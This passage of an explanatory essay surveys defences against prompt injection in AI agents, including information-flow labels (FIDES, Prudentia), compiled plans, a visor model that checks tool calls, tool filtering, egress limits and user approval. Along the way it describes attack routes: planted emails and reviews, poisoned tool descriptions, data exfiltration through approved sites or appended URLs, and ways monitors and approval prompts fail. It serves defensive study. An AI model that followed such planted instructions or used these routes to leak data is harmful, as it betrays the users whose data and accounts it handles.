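FIDES, a system from Microsoft, also hides outside text and checks each tool call, but it lets the agent plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One records whether it is trusted. The other records who may read it. If the software computes z from x and y, the new label is the combination of the old ones:

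ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read a budget, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read a contract, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

The agent's context also has labels, and it becomes untrusted once the agent has read something untrusted. The policies allow an action with real consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. They allow a call that sends data out if the agent chose it in a trusted context or if every recipient has permission to read the data.

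With these tests alone, an agent would lose most of its powers after opening its first email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in hidden variables, and the planning model receives only the variables' names. Costa and colleagues illustrate this with three requests about a user's latest three emails.

| Request | What FIDES does | What the planning model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Send the emails to a colleague on Slack | Passes the hidden emails to the messaging tool | Nothing from the emails |
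| Send the colleague a summary | Has an isolated model write the summary into another hidden variable | Nothing from the emails |
| Create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting | Has an isolated model answer yes or no, then extract the details into a hidden variable | One yes or no |

In the third request, the next step depends on what the emails contain, so the planning model needs some information about them. If it receives only a yes or no, an attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. Strictly speaking, the model's context is now untrusted, and the developer has to choose a policy that allows this.

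If such an answer isn't enough, the planning model can open the hidden variable and read its full contents. This makes the context untrusted, and from then on the policies restrict what the agent can do. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, CaMeL doesn't offer this choice because its plan can't depend on what the tools return.

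### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages in the table are the honest tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policy checks, no hidden variables | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
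| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The researchers report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent that also had the policy checks. But it completed far fewer than an agent with no protection, about 52% compared with 82% if each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks counts equally. Kolluri and colleagues likewise put the loss from CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%. The loss is smaller with better models. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks rose to 16%. The models tested are now old, so the loss today may be lower.

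The zeros for FIDES with policy checks came after the researchers read the records and reclassified three attacks that AgentDojo's scoring program had counted as successful. They did not count an attack if the software had blocked the call, if the policy allowed the action, or if the attacker had changed only some text and not the agent's actions. They also marked every type of field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. A company labelling its own data won't know which fields future attacks will use, and any field it wrongly marks as trusted would be open to attack.

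The researchers tested only fixed attacks, but this matters less here than it does for trained models. If the labels are right, the software blocks a forbidden transfer however persuasive the planted text is.

### Counting approvals as well as tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind FIDES, argue that comparisons like this are unfair. Real agents seldom run without supervision. They ask a person before taking serious actions, while the benchmark lets the unprotected agent do whatever it likes. With labels, an agent has to ask only when it can't show that an action is allowed. The researchers therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals each:

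TCR@k = (1/n) × (number of tasks completed with at most k approvals)

Here n is the number of tasks. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes eight: five without help, two with one approval each and one with three. Then TCR@0 is 50%, TCR@1 is 70% and TCR@3 is 80%. The researchers also count the total approvals on completed tasks, here 0 + 2 + 3 = 5.

On AgentDojo, basic labels cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planning model is given the policies and can plan around them. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it cut the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark for web agents in which no task's steps depend on what the agent reads.

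Prudentia can also ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If a user wants the agent to work through ten items in an email, the agent would normally have to ask for approval ten times. The user can instead vouch for the email once, and the agent then treats it as trusted. But the user has to see everything in the email that the model will see, because vouching for the email gives any hidden text in it the user's own authority.

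The researchers counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed that people would approve correct calls. Their results show that labels can make many approval requests unnecessary, but not whether people answer the remaining ones more carefully.

### Compiling web tasks

Web agents are harder to protect because one page mixes text from the site, its sellers and its customers. Piet and colleagues propose compile-and-execute, in which a model writes the whole program before it sees any page, as in CaMeL. The program can call named functions for the site, such as searching the catalogue or adding an item to the basket. To interpret text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which returns a value of a fixed type.

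Six annotators assessed how many of the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, would suit this approach. They judged that an ordinary program with no language model at run time could do 699 of them (81%). The other 161 needed a quarantined model to interpret something, such as whether a review was negative, so planted text could influence the result. None needed a new plan partway through. The shares differ by site, and only two of the 23 tasks on the copy of Wikipedia could be done without a quarantined model.

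The annotators did not run any of these programs. They also assumed that every website offers a complete and trustworthy set of functions, but few do. The existing interface of WebArena's forum supports only a third of the forum's 129 tasks. An agent can use a browser instead, but clicking the same point on the screen may open a product on one page and buy it on another, so writing a program as a series of clicks doesn't guarantee what it will do.

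Someone could write the missing functions for each site, perhaps with a language model's help, but Piet and colleagues warn that using a model creates another opening for attack. If the model studies live pages while writing a function to fetch reviews, a planted review could make it include code that sends data elsewhere. Every later task that used the function would be unsafe. They want people or analysis software to check such code before anyone relies on it, but say that doing this for many changing websites is still an open problem.

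### Checking each call with another model

In AgentVisor, a second model, the visor, checks every tool call before it runs. The agent otherwise works as usual, without a fixed program or special interface. Ying and colleagues designed it after observing that models often identify an injection when asked about it directly, yet still follow it while using tools. The visor receives the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured record of earlier steps, but not the web page or email.

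The visor checks whether the system prompt permits the tool, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. If a check fails, the visor sends the agent the reason, and the agent can propose one revised call. The software runs that call without another check.

Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65%, and an average loss of 1.45% in completed tasks compared with no defence. That loss is much smaller than FIDES's, but the visor is a language model and can make mistakes, so it offers no guarantee. The test was also fairly easy. The researchers used seven handwritten attacks and none optimised by a program. Without a defence, six of the seven succeeded in less than 4% of cases when planted in outside content, and the seventh succeeded in 45%.

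The request about Bob's file would also be difficult for the visor. It has the user's request to email Bob, but not the notes. Unless Bob's address appears in the record of earlier steps, the visor has nothing to compare the proposed address with. If the record includes a summary of the notes, the attacker may have influenced the summary too.

### Where the guarantees stop

CaMeL and FIDES give guarantees about which actions an agent takes and where its data goes, but not about whether the content is right. Whoever can edit the meeting notes can still choose which file Bob receives, and a planted email can make the isolated model produce an empty summary. Both are examples of outcome manipulation, which changes the result of a task without changing the task itself.

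A stricter policy could also require the file's name to come from a trusted source, but that would block this request, because the user asked the agent to take the name from the notes. CaMeL could instead ask the user to confirm the name before sending the file. This adds a question, but the user would probably notice a payroll file in place of an agenda. When several sources cover the same question, software can also use the most common answer, but here there is only one set of notes.

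Piet and colleagues reply that the damage is at least limited, because an attacker can influence a choice the program already contains but can't add a new action. How much harm the attacker can still do depends on the program. A wrong entry in a list of book recommendations does little harm. But if the program approves changes to a company's software whenever a quarantined model judges them valid, one wrong judgement could let in malicious code.

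Other tasks can't be planned in advance, such as when a user tells an agent to read the day's emails and carry out whatever requests they contain. In AgentDojo, the next step depends on the data in 20 of the 97 tasks, including more than two-fifths of the banking and Slack tasks. WebArena had no task that needed a new plan, but a task can depend on the data without needing one. For example, a program with one "if" can create an event when an email requests a meeting. Neither benchmark measures how often real users give an agent an open-ended list of jobs.

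For such a list, the agent can either ask the user to confirm that the data can be trusted, or read it and then work under restrictions. It can also choose from a fixed menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message, so that planted text can influence which action it chooses but can't add new ones.

All these designs also rely on parts they don't check. Costa and colleagues assume the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so a poisoned description would reach the planning model with full authority. Hidden variables don't protect against this, but signing and pinning the tools can help.

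### Permissions and outgoing connections

The simplest way for a developer to reduce the harm without a new architecture is to give the agent fewer tools. Before the agent reads any outside text, AgentDojo's Tool Filter defence has a language model look at the user's request and remove every tool the task doesn't need. In Costa and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, Tool Filter cut successful attacks from 152 to 20, about as many as FIDES allowed without its policy checks.

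Limiting an agent to the tools its task requires can't help when the attacker wants to misuse one of those tools. An agent that has to pay a bill must keep its payment tool. The developer can restrict the tool itself, for example by setting a spending limit or a list of approved payees. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't settle which actions the agent has permission to take there.

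Restricting an agent's outgoing connections protects against data theft even when the model has been completely fooled. The main difficulty is finding every route out. The EchoLeak researchers, for example, extracted data through a site on Microsoft's own approved list. Meta suggests that an agent should open only addresses from trusted sources, and none that it has put together itself. This would stop the common trick of adding a secret to the end of a web address, but it would also block many ordinary searches, which require the agent to put the user's query in the address.

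### Confirmation by the user

Developers often rely on the user for the final check. Kolluri and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, a code editor, can read files without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. They say OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also ask before consequential actions.

Approval can fail because the user can't see the relevant details, as when Cursor's dialog hid the part of the message that contained a stolen key. It can also fail because the user has stopped reading the requests. Users have less reason to read each one as attacks become rarer. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day for 250 working days and one request is hostile, the user has to notice that one among 12,500.

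Willison points out that this affects careful people too. Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email in 2025 while tired from jet lag. Costa and colleagues list both fatigue and deception as weaknesses of approval. None of these researchers measured how often users approve a hostile call, so it is hard to say how much protection approval gives. Asking for approval is probably more useful for a few large decisions, such as a payment to a new recipient, than for every file edit.

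### Separate sessions

Planted text works only while it is in the agent's context, so a developer can have the agent read untrusted pages in one session and use private data in another. The agent can also drop text it no longer needs. Willison describes a pattern in which a chatbot turns a customer's question about a car into a database query, then removes the question from its context before it writes the answer. This would also remove any instruction the customer had added, such as one to give a large discount. However, the query remains in the context, and the customer may have influenced it.

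Long-term memory weakens the separation, as Chu also warns, because an agent may save planted text and retrieve it weeks later. The software would have to keep the "untrusted" label on everything the agent saves, so that the agent doesn't treat an old note as the user's words in a new session.

### What developers have deployed

In 2025 and 2026, companies mostly made these plainer kinds of changes to their products. For example, Google added more confirmation requests to Gemini, and GitHub added Lockdown mode. Both companies were responding to attacks that researchers had demonstrated, or to closely related ones.

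Companies have also published general guidance. *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Willison, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Google described what it called an "aspirational framework" for secure agents. OpenAI published a guide for companies in August 2026. Such guidance is weak evidence of what a company's products do.

At the same time, some agents have gained more freedom. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans, which he takes as a sign that the company has great confidence in it. If the mode asks users fewer questions, as its name suggests, it causes less fatigue but relies more on the software's judgement. He also calls ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, very powerful and extraordinarily confusing. Ordinary users of such a product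 may find it hard to tell which of the three conditions for data theft it meets.

### Can the flaw ever be removed?

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argued that prompt injection may never be fully prevented, because a language model doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. Training a model to rank its sources, marking outside text and screening for attacks are all attempts to add that distinction. He therefore wants developers to rely most on ordinary software that limits what the system can do. He also recommends detailed logs, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and failed tool calls could reveal the early attempts. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

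The record of broken defences supports Willison. *The Attacker Moves Second* used automated searches and also had 500 people compete for prizes from a $20,000 fund. Between them, those people defeated all 12 defences, Willison notes. The researchers still hoped that better evaluations would lead to reliable defences, but Willison did not share their optimism.

One reply is that a model that predicts the next token can still learn a distinction very well. Models have learned many rules that nobody built into their structure, and Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly all the attacks in the comparison described earlier. Meta seems to leave open the possibility of a reliable defence, since it offers its rule for use "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection".

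The other reply comes from Kolluri and colleagues, who write that correct labels and policies provably eliminate these attacks by design. Their claim is about the whole system, in which a confused model can't carry out a forbidden action, while David C is writing about the model itself, which planted text can always confuse. He also refers readers to the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on limiting attacks through design. They still disagree about cases like Bob's file, where the attacker changes the result without a forbidden action, because neither labels nor policies eliminate those cases.

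David C worries most that companies will defend against prompt injection too late, as they did with SQL injection. SQL injection had a reliable fix, yet by his account attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults made such attacks rare only after a decade of data leaks. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection from the start.
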